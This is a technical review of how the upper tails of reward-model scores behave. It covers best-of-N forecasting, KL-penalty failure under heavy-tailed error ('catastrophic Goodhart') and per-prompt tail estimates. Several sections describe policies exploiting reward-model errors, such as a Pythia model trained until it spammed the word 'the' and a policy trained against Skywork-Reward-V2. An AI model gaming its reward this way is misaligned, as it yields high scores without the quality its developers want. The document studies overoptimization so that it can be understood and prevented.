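If scores are continuous, the percentile of the best of N responses has a distribution that depends only on N. For N = 8, the percentile falls between the 69th and the 99.4th 90% of the time. For N = 1,000, the range is the 99.7th to the 99.995th. The outcome at N = 8 therefore depends on the part of the score distribution between its middle and its far tail, and a fit that is good up to the 99th percentile is usually enough. At N = 1,000, scores below the 99th percentile have no practical effect.

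The error bound in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* expresses the same point. If m is the number of scores used for the forecast and the top fraction α of the distribution is exactly Gaussian, then with high probability the error is at most a constant times

√(log N / m) + (1 − α/2)^N.

The square-root term accounts for the error from estimating the tail with few scores. The second term is the chance that none of the N responses lands in the top α/2, in which case the best one comes from the part of the distribution that the method leaves out. With α = 0.2, this chance is 43% at N = 8, 0.003% at N = 100, and negligible at N = 1,000.

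| Source | Scores per fit | Models in the check | How the authors judged the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 3 to 32 | One reward model | Histograms, by eye |
| Raman and colleagues | 90 | Four language models, three reward models | Success of the resulting allocation |
| Jacobson and colleagues | 15 to 240 | Four language models, three reward models | Percentile of the best score among held-out scores |
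| *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* | 5,000 for two openings | One language model, one reward model | Q–Q plots for two openings, histograms for nine |

A sample of 5,000 contains about 15 scores above the 99.7th percentile, a sample of 960 about three, and a sample of 90 usually none. Of these fits, only those to two openings of one AIME problem directly cover the range that matters at N = 1,000. The broader evidence from Jacobson and colleagues is strong for N up to a few hundred but is extrapolation beyond that.

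The tail-guided search extrapolates further than its validation suggests. In use, it draws only 20 to 65 scores per opening and fits the top 10%, so each fit relies on two to seven scores. Even if the assumption about the tail is correct, an estimate of σ from seven scores is typically off by 30% or more, which shifts the predicted best of 1,000 by about half a standard deviation.

### What a wrong fit costs

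Raman and colleagues compared three fits by using each in their allocation method. They measured the win rate, which is how often the sum of the five best scores was higher than under an equal split of the same budget, with ties counting half. A win rate of 0.50 means no benefit. They chose a kernel density estimate because their histograms showed mostly smooth distributions with a few peaks and sometimes a skew. The kernel estimate had the highest median win rate in 29 of 36 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset. A Gaussian was best in four, a skew-normal distribution was best in one, and two were ties. Many differences were only 0.01 or 0.02, but some were large. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the reward model FsfairX on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the medians were 0.62 for the kernel estimate, 0.53 for the Gaussian and 0.49 for the skew-normal.

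The skew-normal distribution is a Gaussian with an extra parameter for skew. It was fitted by maximum likelihood, so by that criterion it should match the 90 observed scores at least as well as a plain Gaussian. Yet its win rate fell below 0.50 in 14 of the 36 combinations, including all nine with Qwen.

One possible reason is that the extra parameter controls both the skew and the upper tail. The upper tail of a skew-normal with a skewness of −0.75 falls off like that of a Gaussian with only 0.41 times the overall standard deviation. In the mixture with 8% failures, which is about equally skewed, the true factor is 0.78. A few bad responses would therefore lead the fit to predict almost no benefit from further sampling.

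Kernel density estimates extrapolate poorly beyond the observed scores, as the tail-guided search paper points out. With 90 scores, the kernel on each score has a standard deviation about 0.41 times that of the sample, so the estimate ends soon after the highest score. This matters little in the experiment by Raman and colleagues, where no prompt can receive more than 240 responses. For Gaussian scores, going from 90 responses to 240 raises the expected best score by only 0.34 standard deviations. At N = 10,000, the expected best would be about 1.4 standard deviations higher than at 90, and most of that increase would lie beyond the range the estimate covers.

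A win rate can be low even when the fit is good. For Qwen with ArmoRM, the kernel estimate's win rate was only 0.54 on AlpacaEval and 0.49 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts. Raman and colleagues found that most of this pair's score distributions were skewed to the left, much more so than for Qwen with the other two reward models. They argue that an equal split of samples is already close to optimal for such distributions, so even a perfect forecast would gain little.

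Spread alone was not a good enough basis for allocating responses either. When Raman and colleagues divided the remaining responses in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, the median win rate on AlpacaEval was between 0.48 and 0.50 for all 12 pairs of models. This rule also does not account for the highest of the first 90 scores.

Wan and colleagues are concerned with low outliers, which can make their method sample for too long. Suppose nine scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth is −8. The standard deviation rises to 2.7, so the fit overstates the chance of high scores and the method keeps sampling. They therefore replace any score below the forecast's 1st percentile with the current mean when updating the fit. On average, this brought the stopping point closer to the optimum. However, the first three scores bypass the filter, and the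 forecast after three scores is so wide that its 1st percentile lies about seven scale units below the mean.

Jacobson and colleagues measured most directly how much a poor forecast hurts performance. After a first batch of 40 responses, their uncorrected shifted exponential underestimated the expected gain from a second batch of 40 by 49%, so the method stopped too early. When responses were expensive, it did worse than best-of-N with a well-chosen fixed N. They corrected the forecasts with a regression trained on other prompts, which reduced the average bias at that batch size to about 1%. If waiting time is ignored, the corrected method matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10% fewer responses. With the true percentiles, it would have needed 25% fewer.

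## The search for heavy tails in two open reward models

Methods that allocate samples need the upper tail to forecast the next good score. Kwa and colleagues studied the tail to find out whether a KL penalty, which keeps a policy near the reference policy, limits how much the policy can exploit errors in its reward model. They proved that the penalty can fail to do this if the error is heavy-tailed, and then measured the scores of two open reward models to see whether such tails occur. These appear to be the first published measurements made for this purpose.

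### Why a heavy tail defeats a KL penalty

The proof picks a high score t and builds a policy that produces responses above t more often, so that they make up a share c/t of its output, where c is any fixed number. Each of these responses scores at least t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log(new chance of exceeding t / old chance of exceeding t).

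If the tail is heavy, this logarithm grows more slowly than t. Raising t therefore drives the KL divergence towards zero, while the gain in score stays at c or above. Since c can be any number, a policy can raise its score by any amount with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

For example, suppose scores follow a power law, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³. The table compares this with an exponential tail, where the chance is e^(−t), for c = 10. In every row, the average score rises by about 15 points for the power law and about 10 for the exponential.

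| Score level t | New share of responses above t | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a light tail, any policy that raises the mean score by a given amount needs a minimum KL divergence. In the exponential example, a gain of 10 points requires at least 7.6 nats. With standard Gaussian scores, it requires at least 50.

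To apply the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of every response scoring above t by the same factor. The divergence between the two policies' response distributions then equals the divergence between their score distributions. A policy with these probabilities exists because a language model can in principle produce any distribution over texts, one token at a time.

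If quality itself is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy must have nearly the same average quality, so nearly all of its extra score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and the KL divergence both grow during training, in which case quality could improve. In the last row of the table, the reference policy produces a response above t with probability 10⁻¹⁵, so an algorithm that learns from sampled responses would practically never encounter one. In the first row the probability is one in a million, so a large training run could sample such a response.

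### Why independent light-tailed error does less harm

The ideal KL-regularized policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/λ). If the score is quality plus error, this factor splits into exp(quality/λ) × exp(error/λ). When error is independent of quality, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality and cancels out. Quality then has the same distribution as if the developer had optimized quality itself with the same λ. As λ shrinks, average quality grows without limit if quality has no upper bound.

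The error still makes optimization less efficient. If quality and error are Gaussian with equal variances, half of the KL divergence comes from selecting for errors that happen to raise the score. The calculation also requires tails somewhat thinner than exponential, because with exactly exponential tails no best policy exists once λ is small enough.

Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for a policy that picks at random among all responses above a proxy threshold, so the problem isn't limited to KL divergence. The outcome depends on how much quality helps a response pass the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and the error has the power-law tail from the table. A response of quality 0 needs an error above 1,000 and a response of quality 2 needs one above 998, which is only 0.6% more likely. Selection therefore barely favors the better response, and as the threshold rises, average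 quality falls back to that of the reference policy. But with standard Gaussian error and a threshold of 10, the response of quality 2 is about 80 million times more likely to pass.

Exponential error lies between these cases. With an average error of 1, two extra points of quality make a response about 7.4 (e²) times more likely to pass, however high the threshold. If quality follows a standard Gaussian, its average among the selected responses levels off at 1. Kwa and colleagues' guarantee for thresholds therefore requires error tails that fall faster than any exponential, a stricter condition than light tails. Gui and colleagues later found a similar contrast when quality has an upper limit. Extra samples eventually hurt under heavy-tailed error but keep helping, very slowly, under Gaussian error.

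Simulations by Kwa and colleagues show that the decline in quality can begin at modest N. They set the standard deviation of quality to 2 and that of error to 1, so most of the variation in the score came from quality. They repeated best-of-N 100 times for values of N up to 65,536. Quality kept rising with Gaussian error, but it rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried with log-normal or Student's t error. The decline began at an N of about 100 or 1,000 in five of these, and they put the peak of the sixth near 100,000, which is above the largest N they describe.

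Kwa and colleagues also produced the effect by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO and adding an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, the proxy score passed a billion and the word dominated the responses. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this, so the run shows that the mechanism can work but not that ordinary training triggers it.

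### Scores for random tokens and for generated text

Kwa and colleagues chose two reward models that had done reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark. The smaller is an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the larger is Starling 7B-alpha, from Berkeley.

The search used two samples of text. One was 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, each token drawn uniformly at random, which produces gibberish. The other was 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat generated at temperature 1. These were at most 133 tokens long, and each began with five random tokens instead of a user's request.

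The main text of the paper names Llama 7B-chat as one of the models that scored the random sequences. This seems to be a slip, because the results and the captions name Starling, and Llama 7B-chat is a chat model rather than a reward model. On that reading, there are three sets of scores:

| Reward model | Texts | Skew | Normal Q–Q plot | Conclusion of Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | Not described | Close to Gaussian | Light tail |
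| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences | Slightly right | Heavier than Gaussian | Ambiguous |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat | Left | Roughly Gaussian | Light tail |

The ambiguity in the second row comes from the far end of the distribution. On the exponential Q–Q plot, one outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but the plot as a whole is consistent with either a heavy or a light tail. The Hill estimate is about 0.20 at higher values and fluctuates at lower ones. Taken literally, 0.20 means a power law with exponent 5, but an exponential distribution that starts at zero gives 0.18 for its top 1%, and a standard Gaussian gives 0.21 for its top 5%. Kwa and colleagues also consider the estimate consistent with a light tail. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that they neither fitted a parametric tail nor tested whether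 their estimates were stable across thresholds.

The evidence is more consistent for the generated text. The Hill plot never settles at the constant value a power law would produce, and the exponential Q–Q plot bends downwards, which indicates a light tail. Aouad and colleagues later found a similar left skew within single prompts, using a much larger reward model.

Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the generated text than to the random tokens. Their theorems support this choice because they concern scores under the reference policy, and nobody would start training from a policy that emits random tokens. Still, the Starling results show that one reward model can have differently shaped tails on different kinds of text, so whether a tail is light depends on the text source as well as the reward model.

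### The price of the best sequence found

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scores unusually high. The best one scored 2.2377. They then calculated how much a policy would gain by producing this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaving like Llama 7B-chat.

The average score of Llama's own texts was −0.3329, and the natural logarithm of the probability that Llama writes the sequence was −1,339.70. The gain and the cost are therefore

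gain = 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257,

KL divergence ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats.

The paper gives these results, but both formulas have a minus sign where there should be a plus. As printed, they would give a gain of 0.019 and a negative divergence, which is impossible.

Whether 0.0257 is a small gain depends on the reward model's scale. *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025) lists the standard deviations of six other reward models on one dataset, and they range from 0.14 to 1,697. A fairer test is to compare the gain with that of another policy with the same divergence of 13.35 nats, one that responds only with texts scoring in the top 1 in 630,000. If the scores are Gaussian, those texts average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The sequence would give the larger gain only if Starling's standard deviation were below about 0.005, far less than that of any of the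 six.

If the policy uses the sequence less often, its gain in score and its KL divergence shrink almost in proportion, so at any small share it still gains only about 0.002 points per nat. A sequence this improbable would need a score above 1,300 to yield one point per nat. Its probability is equivalent to about one chance in 24,000 for each of its 133 tokens, so it is nothing like ordinary text.

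However, the calculation covers only one sequence. Llama may be far more likely to write other texts with the same score, and a policy could use those instead. The result therefore shows that a policy can't gain much reward from this sequence without diverging far from Llama, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the tail. The search was also limited, since Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible sequences at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. They say that stronger search methods could still find a heavy tail.

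### From light-tailed scores to light-tailed errors

None of these measurements includes a gold reward, so they describe proxy scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues call light-tailed scores "a strong indication" of light-tailed error. They acknowledge that quality and error could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out in the score, but consider this unusual.

If error is independent of quality, the inference is sound and easy to prove. Let m be the median quality. Whatever the error is, quality is at least m half the time, so the score exceeds x + m at least half as often as the error exceeds x. Turned around, this means that

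chance(error > x) ≤ 2 × chance(score > x + m).

If the right-hand side shrinks exponentially fast, so does the left.

Without independence, the inference can fail. Suppose a reward model scores computer programs but can't detect security flaws. Its scores are Gaussian, and each program's true quality is its score minus the damage from its flaws. The error then equals the damage, which is usually small but has a heavy tail. A plot of the scores would not show this tail. In general, a large overestimate requires either a high score or very low quality. Light-tailed scores make only the first rare, so the inference holds only if quality also has a light lower tail.

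In this example, whether optimization does harm depends on how damage relates to the score, not on the heavy tail of the error. If the two are unrelated, selecting high-scoring programs doesn't select for damage, and average value rises point for point with the score. If high-scoring programs tend to be more dangerous, average value can fall as the score rises, even though every score comes from a Gaussian.

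The two main theorems therefore need different evidence. The theorem about unbounded gains at almost no KL divergence depends on the tail of the score itself. If the scores are light-tailed under the reference policy, no policy can achieve such gains, however the errors are distributed. Kwa and colleagues measured the right quantity for this theorem and didn't need to infer the tail of the errors from the scores. The guarantee that quality keeps rising also requires independence, which a histogram of scores can't test.

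Kwa and colleagues doubt that error and quality are independent, and they use this to explain why their finding of light tails is compatible with the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. They also mention two other possibilities. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI might have heavier-tailed errors than open ones.

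### Limits and later evidence

A sample of 16,000 texts can miss texts that are rare but common enough to matter. Suppose one text in 100,000 scored 1,000 points above the average. The sample would have an 85% chance of containing none of them. Yet a policy that increased their share to 1% would raise the average score by about 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.06 nats. The plots can't exclude this case, and the search for extreme sequences only partly covers it.

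The texts also differ from those in real training. They are 133 tokens long, much shorter than most chatbot responses, and five random tokens took the place of a request, so Starling had no real question to judge the texts against. The sample also pools texts with different beginnings, so a heavy tail that occurred for most prompts would show up, but one confined to a few unusual kinds of prompt could easily go unnoticed. Finally, the search covered only two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and both are now several generations old.

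No later study seems to have repeated the whole experiment on newer reward models, but some have repeated parts of it. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* provides the most direct evidence. Skywork-Reward-V2's scores for 5,000 completions of the same opening had nearly Gaussian upper tails. That sample avoids the pooling problem, but it comes from a single mathematics question.

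In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to create heavy tails to study. They trained a small proxy reward model, whose scores looked close to Gaussian, and raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This makes Gaussian scores heavy-tailed without changing their order. With the 8th power, for example, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004.

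This transformation would not affect best-of-N, but it changes KL-regularized training. With the transformed scores, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. Because the ranking of responses hadn't changed, the experiment is good evidence that tail weight alone can cause overoptimization in this kind of training, although the gold reward was another model's score.

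Zhang and colleagues then replaced KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. With this penalty, gold reward usually rose and leveled off. The power-law example shows why. At t = 1,000, the policy raises the chance of a very high score from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which produces a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of 11.5 nats. At t = 100,000, the KL divergence falls to 0.0024 nats, while the Rényi divergence rises to 16.1. Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in score for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions.

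In another experiment, they trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in a version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of its scores became heavier than a Gaussian's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A tail can be heavier than a Gaussian's without being heavy in the sense of the theorems, and these scores come from a policy in training rather than from the reference policy. Still, the result suggests that a reward model whose scores look Gaussian on ordinary text can behave differently on text produced by optimization.

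## Tail estimates made separately for each prompt

A pooled sample can hide a heavy tail that occurs on only a few kinds of prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen avoided this problem by estimating the tail for each prompt separately. Their method, *Best-of-Tails*, uses the estimate to set how strongly it favors high-scoring responses. They found light tails on some prompts and heavy tails on others. This is compatible with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues reported, because the two groups define a heavy tail differently.

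### Estimates for 500 prompts

As described earlier, the method applies the Hill estimator to 1/gap, where the gap is a score's distance from a maximum of 1. Hsu and colleagues assume that near the maximum

Pr(gap ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ),

and the result is an estimate of κ. It uses only the top √N scores, so 1,024 responses supply 32 of them.

They applied this to 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, with 1,024 responses each from a small Pythia model. They plot the 500 estimates and describe them as ranging from light to heavy, but give no figures for the range in the text. The best indication of a typical value is a constant in their selection rule, which they normally set to the median estimate and which was 0.1 for these prompts. With κ = 0.1, halving the gap cuts the share of responses by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

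Some of the variation must be noise, because the standard error of a Hill estimate from 32 scores is about 18% of its value. Even if κ were exactly 0.1 for all 500 prompts, the estimates would range from about 0.055 to 0.16. Hsu and colleagues do not compare the observed spread with the spread expected from noise alone.

### Heavy tails that end at a maximum

In *Best-of-Tails*, a heavy tail means that many responses score close to the maximum. If κ = 9 and the formula holds over the whole range, the average score is 0.9, and no selection method can raise it by more than 0.1. An optimizer therefore has little to gain when κ is large, whereas its gains are unlimited under a heavy tail as Kwa and colleagues define it.

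Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes a tail by a shape parameter ξ. This parameter is positive for power laws, zero for exponential and Gaussian tails, and negative for tails that stop at a finite maximum. The formula for the gap corresponds to ξ = −κ. Since a Hill estimate of κ is never negative, the method can't detect a power-law tail. A larger κ also means a more negative ξ, so the tails that Hsu and colleagues call heavier are the ones that stop more abruptly. Their estimates also describe proxy scores rather than errors, so they don't directly show whether errors are light-tailed.

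### From the estimate to a selection rule

Best-of-Tails picks one of the N responses at random, with weights that depend on the scores. It interpolates between two existing methods, soft best-of-N and inference-time pessimism. Soft best-of-N gives each response the weight exp(score/λ), which strongly favors the top scores when λ is small. Inference-time pessimism uses weights that rise only linearly with the score, so an overrated response is less likely to be picked.

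Hsu and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much true reward a rule can lose compared with the best policy. When κ is large, there is little proxy score to gain, and the bound is lowest for the linear weights. When κ is small, high scores are rare and exponential weights are better at finding them. The method therefore sets a parameter α for each prompt:

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

weight = [1 + (α − 1) × score/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

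As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they are linear. With λ = 0.1 and two responses scoring 0.9 and 0.8, exponential weights make the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the other, and linear weights make it 1.11 times as likely. A prompt with κ equal to κ₀ gets α = 1.5 and a ratio of 1.21, which is much closer to the cautious linear rule than to the aggressive exponential one.

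Because κ₀ is normally the median estimate, half of the prompts get an α above 1.5, however heavy or light their tails are. The method only needs to rank prompts by κ. An estimate of 0.1 indicates a light tail even by the definition in *Best-of-Tails*, yet it gives the middle setting.

The main tests used mathematics and chemistry questions with checkable answers, three language models and four reward models, with N ranging from 1 to 1,024. Hsu and colleagues plot the results as curves but do not tabulate the gains over best-of-N. Under best-of-N, accuracy generally rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The pessimistic rule avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails beat both for Mistral-7B with a 2-billion-parameter reward model on competition mathematics. In other cases it only matched the better of the two, which was best-of-N for Llama-3-3B on college-level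 questions and the pessimistic rule for Gemma-2-2B on grade-school problems. On AlpacaFarm, where another reward model provided the gold reward, Best-of-Tails kept that reward high at large N, while under best-of-N it declined.

These comparisons don't show that the tail estimate caused the improvement. The alternatives were best-of-N and the rules at either end of the range, α = 1 and α = 2. A rule that used α = 1.5 for every prompt might have done just as well, and only a comparison with such a rule would isolate the value of estimating κ. The published curves also average over prompts, so they don't show whether best-of-N did more damage on prompts with high estimates.

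Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for α is a heuristic and that the estimates are noisy below about 50 samples. At N = 50, the estimate of κ uses seven scores. For a prompt with a true κ of 0.1, the estimate would fall between 0.047 and 0.17 in 90% of samples, giving α values between 1.32 and 1.63.

They also warn about distributions with several modes. Suppose that 20 of 1,024 responses score around 0.9 and the rest around 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each group. The top 32 scores include both groups, and the estimate is about 1.1. If 40 responses score around 0.9, the top 32 all come from the better group and the estimate drops to about 0.12. Doubling the number of good responses makes the tail look much lighter, although a heavy tail was supposed to mean that high scores are common.

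### The choice of zero

In the earlier example with the values 20, 14, 11 and 10 and a threshold of 8, adding 100 to every number lowered the Hill estimate from about 0.50 to about 0.05. Adding a larger constant brings the estimate closer to zero, and subtracting a constant just under 8 can make it arbitrarily large. An analyst could therefore obtain any positive estimate by choosing which constant to add or subtract.

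Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry probabilities, as *Poolwise* (2026) and *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) note. Training on numerical ratings instead pulls each prompt's scores towards a definite level, as *Poolwise* points out, but the zero of a rating scale is itself a convention. The estimate of about 0.20 for Starling's scores on random tokens also depends on an arbitrary zero, because Kwa and colleagues computed it from raw scores.

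Measuring the gap from a maximum solves the problem only if the maximum shifts with the scores. With one maximum for all prompts, a prompt's average score affects its κ. Suppose two prompts have Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 0.08 and means of 0.2 and 0.6. With 1,024 responses each, the estimates of κ are about 0.05 for the first and 0.14 for the second. With κ₀ = 0.1, their values of α are 1.33 and 1.59. Yet the two distributions have the same shape, and a different but equally valid reward model could swap their means. Some of the variation across the 500 prompts may therefore reflect differences in average score or spread.

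The weights have the same defect. With linear weights and λ = 0.1, responses scoring 0.9 and 0.8 have a weight ratio of 1.11, but subtracting 0.7 from both scores raises the ratio to 1.5. With exponential weights, the ratio would stay the same, because adding a constant to all scores multiplies every weight by the same factor. The exact solution of the optimization problem behind Best-of-Tails includes an adjustable constant for each prompt that would cancel a shift in the scores. Hsu and colleagues mention a constant of this kind in their proof but leave it out of the algorithm.

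Statisticians knew about this problem long before reward models existed. In *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator*, Rácz, Kertész and Eisler (2009) note that a shift makes no difference infinitely far into a power-law tail, where it is tiny compared with the values, but that in finite samples it biases the estimated exponent and makes it more variable. They therefore estimate the shift along with the exponent. In simulated samples of 10,000 values with true exponents of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, their estimates averaged 1.48, 1.97 and 2.46, but varied more than the ordinary method's estimates do on unshifted data.

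Their method works only if the sample reaches far enough into the tail. As a check, they multiply the exponent by the shift, divide by the largest value, and treat a result of 0.1 or more as a warning. For the example with 100 added, the result is 2 × 100/120, or about 1.7. Another solution is the estimator Fraga Alves introduced in 2001, which subtracts a lower score in the same sample from each of the top scores, so any added constant cancels. *A class of unbiased location invariant Hill-type estimators for heavy tailed distributions* (2008) extends that work. Rácz and colleagues caution that the Fraga Alves estimator converges slowly, which is a serious drawback with only 32 scores.

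### A protocol for tail-shape claims

An alternative to the Hill estimator is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a threshold. Adding a constant moves the scores and the threshold together, so the fitted ξ stays the same. Zhou used this approach in June 2026 to test whether language models can differ in tail shape when they have similar averages and similarly large extremes. Zhou fixed the rules in advance and required each pair of models to pass five tests:

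| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Similar averages | The 95% confidence interval for the difference in means lies within ±0.10 |
| Similar extremes | The interval for the difference between the averages of the worst tenth lies within ±0.20 |
| Enough extreme scores | Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold |
| Good fit | An Anderson–Darling test does not reject the fitted distribution at the 5% level |
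| Stable estimate | ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentiles up or down |

A pair that passes counts as different only if the confidence intervals for ξ don't overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10. Zhou applied the protocol to toxicity scores of texts from four language models, with one text for each of 30,000 prompts. No pair met all the requirements, but three results would have looked convincing without them.

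One came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which Zhou added noise to a model's input. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fitted distributions passed the test of fit. With 30,000 prompts the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had only 100 scores above its threshold. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n such scores, and detecting a difference Δ with 80% power at the 5% level takes about

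n = 15.7 × (1 + ξ)²/Δ²

scores per model. For tails near ξ = 0 and a difference of 0.10, that is 1,570.

Another false positive depended on the scale of the scores. The toxicity classifier returns probabilities between 0 and 1, and on that scale ξ was between 0.91 and 1.21, which would indicate very heavy tails. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four models. After a logit transformation, ln(p/(1 − p)), all four passed at the 99th percentile, with ξ between −0.18 and 0.00. Zhou concluded that the heavy tails were an artifact of the upper limit on the scores.

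That explanation is incomplete, because a ceiling alone makes ξ negative. The transformation also changes the tail, since the logit of a small probability is nearly its logarithm, and taking logarithms turns a power law into an exponential. If the logits have an exponential tail with a mean excess of 1, small probabilities follow a power law with ξ = 1 until they approach the ceiling. The tail can therefore be heavy on the probability scale, over a limited range, and light on the logit scale. For reward models, the relevant scale is the one the optimizer uses. Dividing scores by a maximum, as Best-of-Tails does, leaves ξ unchanged, but applying a sigmoid function changes it.

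The remaining false positive came from the choice of threshold. At the 97th percentile, two models' estimates of ξ differed by 0.139 and met every other requirement. The result relied on an estimate of 0.008 for one model, its only positive estimate at any threshold. That model's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds, which is larger than the difference between the two models.

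The negative verdict is less well supported than the three warnings. Only one of the six pairs was similar enough in its averages and extremes to test the hypothesis, and its estimates differed by 0.095, just below the cutoff. That comparison used the 99th percentile as its threshold, which left about 300 scores per model, below the protocol's minimum of 500. In simulations, the criteria detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. Zhou did not test reward models, and points out that the problem with bounded scores does not affect the raw rewards that Kwa and colleagues measured.

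The sample-size requirement is still hard to meet for individual prompts. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, getting 500 scores above it takes 10,000 responses to one prompt. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per prompt, which would provide only about 410 such scores. A generalized Pareto fit to 32 scores from a tail with ξ = −0.1 has a standard error of about 0.16, which is too large to tell whether the tail is bounded, exponential or a power law. The Hill estimate of κ has a standard error of only 0.018 here because it assumes the maximum is known. If the assumed maximum differs from the true endpoint of the prompt's distribution, the estimate will be wrong despite its small standard error.

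Hsu and colleagues had enough data to check this on AlpacaFarm, where they generated 12,600 responses per prompt. That would put 630 scores per prompt above the 95th percentile. They could have used these to fit ξ without assuming a maximum, and to test whether prompts with a high κ at 1,024 responses really have differently shaped tails.

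## Differences in score level and spread between prompts

The arbitrary zero that distorts tail estimates also affects comparisons between prompts. A reward model can score all responses to one prompt higher than those to another, even if the responses are equally good. It can also give the responses to one prompt a wider spread of scores. Both differences change the shape of the pooled distribution, but only some theories of optimization depend on them.

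### A free constant for each prompt

Training on comparisons does not determine the constant c(x) added to every score for a prompt x. This constant matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. For example, if two responses to a coding prompt score 1 and 3, and two responses to a request for a poem score 4 and 5, a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses gets two poems. A reward model that scored both poems 3 points lower would fit the training comparisons equally well, but the developer would then keep one program and one poem.

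Training on numerical ratings instead pulls each prompt's mean score towards its mean rating. *Poolwise*, which presents a protocol for testing how well reward models select responses across prompts, compares the two kinds of training. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings, using five random seeds for each method. Each model then selected the top 30% of a pool of responses from HelpSteer, an older dataset of the same kind.

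On HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4, the responses selected by models trained on ratings had an average helpfulness of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for models trained on comparisons and 2.83 for random selection. But the two kinds of model were about equally good at ranking responses to the same prompt, ordering 68.1% and 66.8% of pairs correctly. Most of the difference in selection therefore probably comes from how the models scored responses to different prompts relative to each other.

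### The share of variance between prompts

To measure such differences, one can split each score into an overall mean, a level shared by all responses to the prompt, and the response's own deviation from that level. The between-prompt share is then

variance of levels / (variance of levels + variance of deviations).

The share of score variance that lies between prompts equals the correlation between the scores of two random responses to the same prompt. A share of 0.5 means that mean scores vary as much between prompts as individual scores do within a prompt. The estimate corrects for the variation in prompt means that chance would produce, so it can be slightly negative.

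| Dataset | Rated responses | Share for human ratings | Share for model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 519 prompts, 2 responses each | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 (six reward models) |
| HelpSteer | 378 prompts, 4 responses each | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 (fifteen reward models, three chat models acting as judges) |

On HelpSteer2, the human ratings show no consistent differences between prompts, but the scores of all six reward models do. The free constant can't fully explain this, because the three models that learned from numerical ratings had shares of 0.34 to 0.57, which overlap with the 0.45 to 0.64 of the three that learned from comparisons. Two Claude models that rated the responses on a fixed scale also had shares in this range, at 0.46 and 0.50.

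Noise in the human ratings may explain part of the gap on HelpSteer, where only one person rated each response. Random rating errors add variance within prompts, which lowers the between-prompt share. Correcting for this raises the human share from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the raters were. The top of that range is typical of the reward models. On HelpSteer2 the correction makes no difference because the observed share is about zero.

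### Information and error in a prompt's level

A high share doesn't show whether the levels are right, and some of the variation is clearly error. The researchers split HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts into a shorter and a longer half, and all 17 models they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts. The difference was as large as 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings differed by only 0.05.

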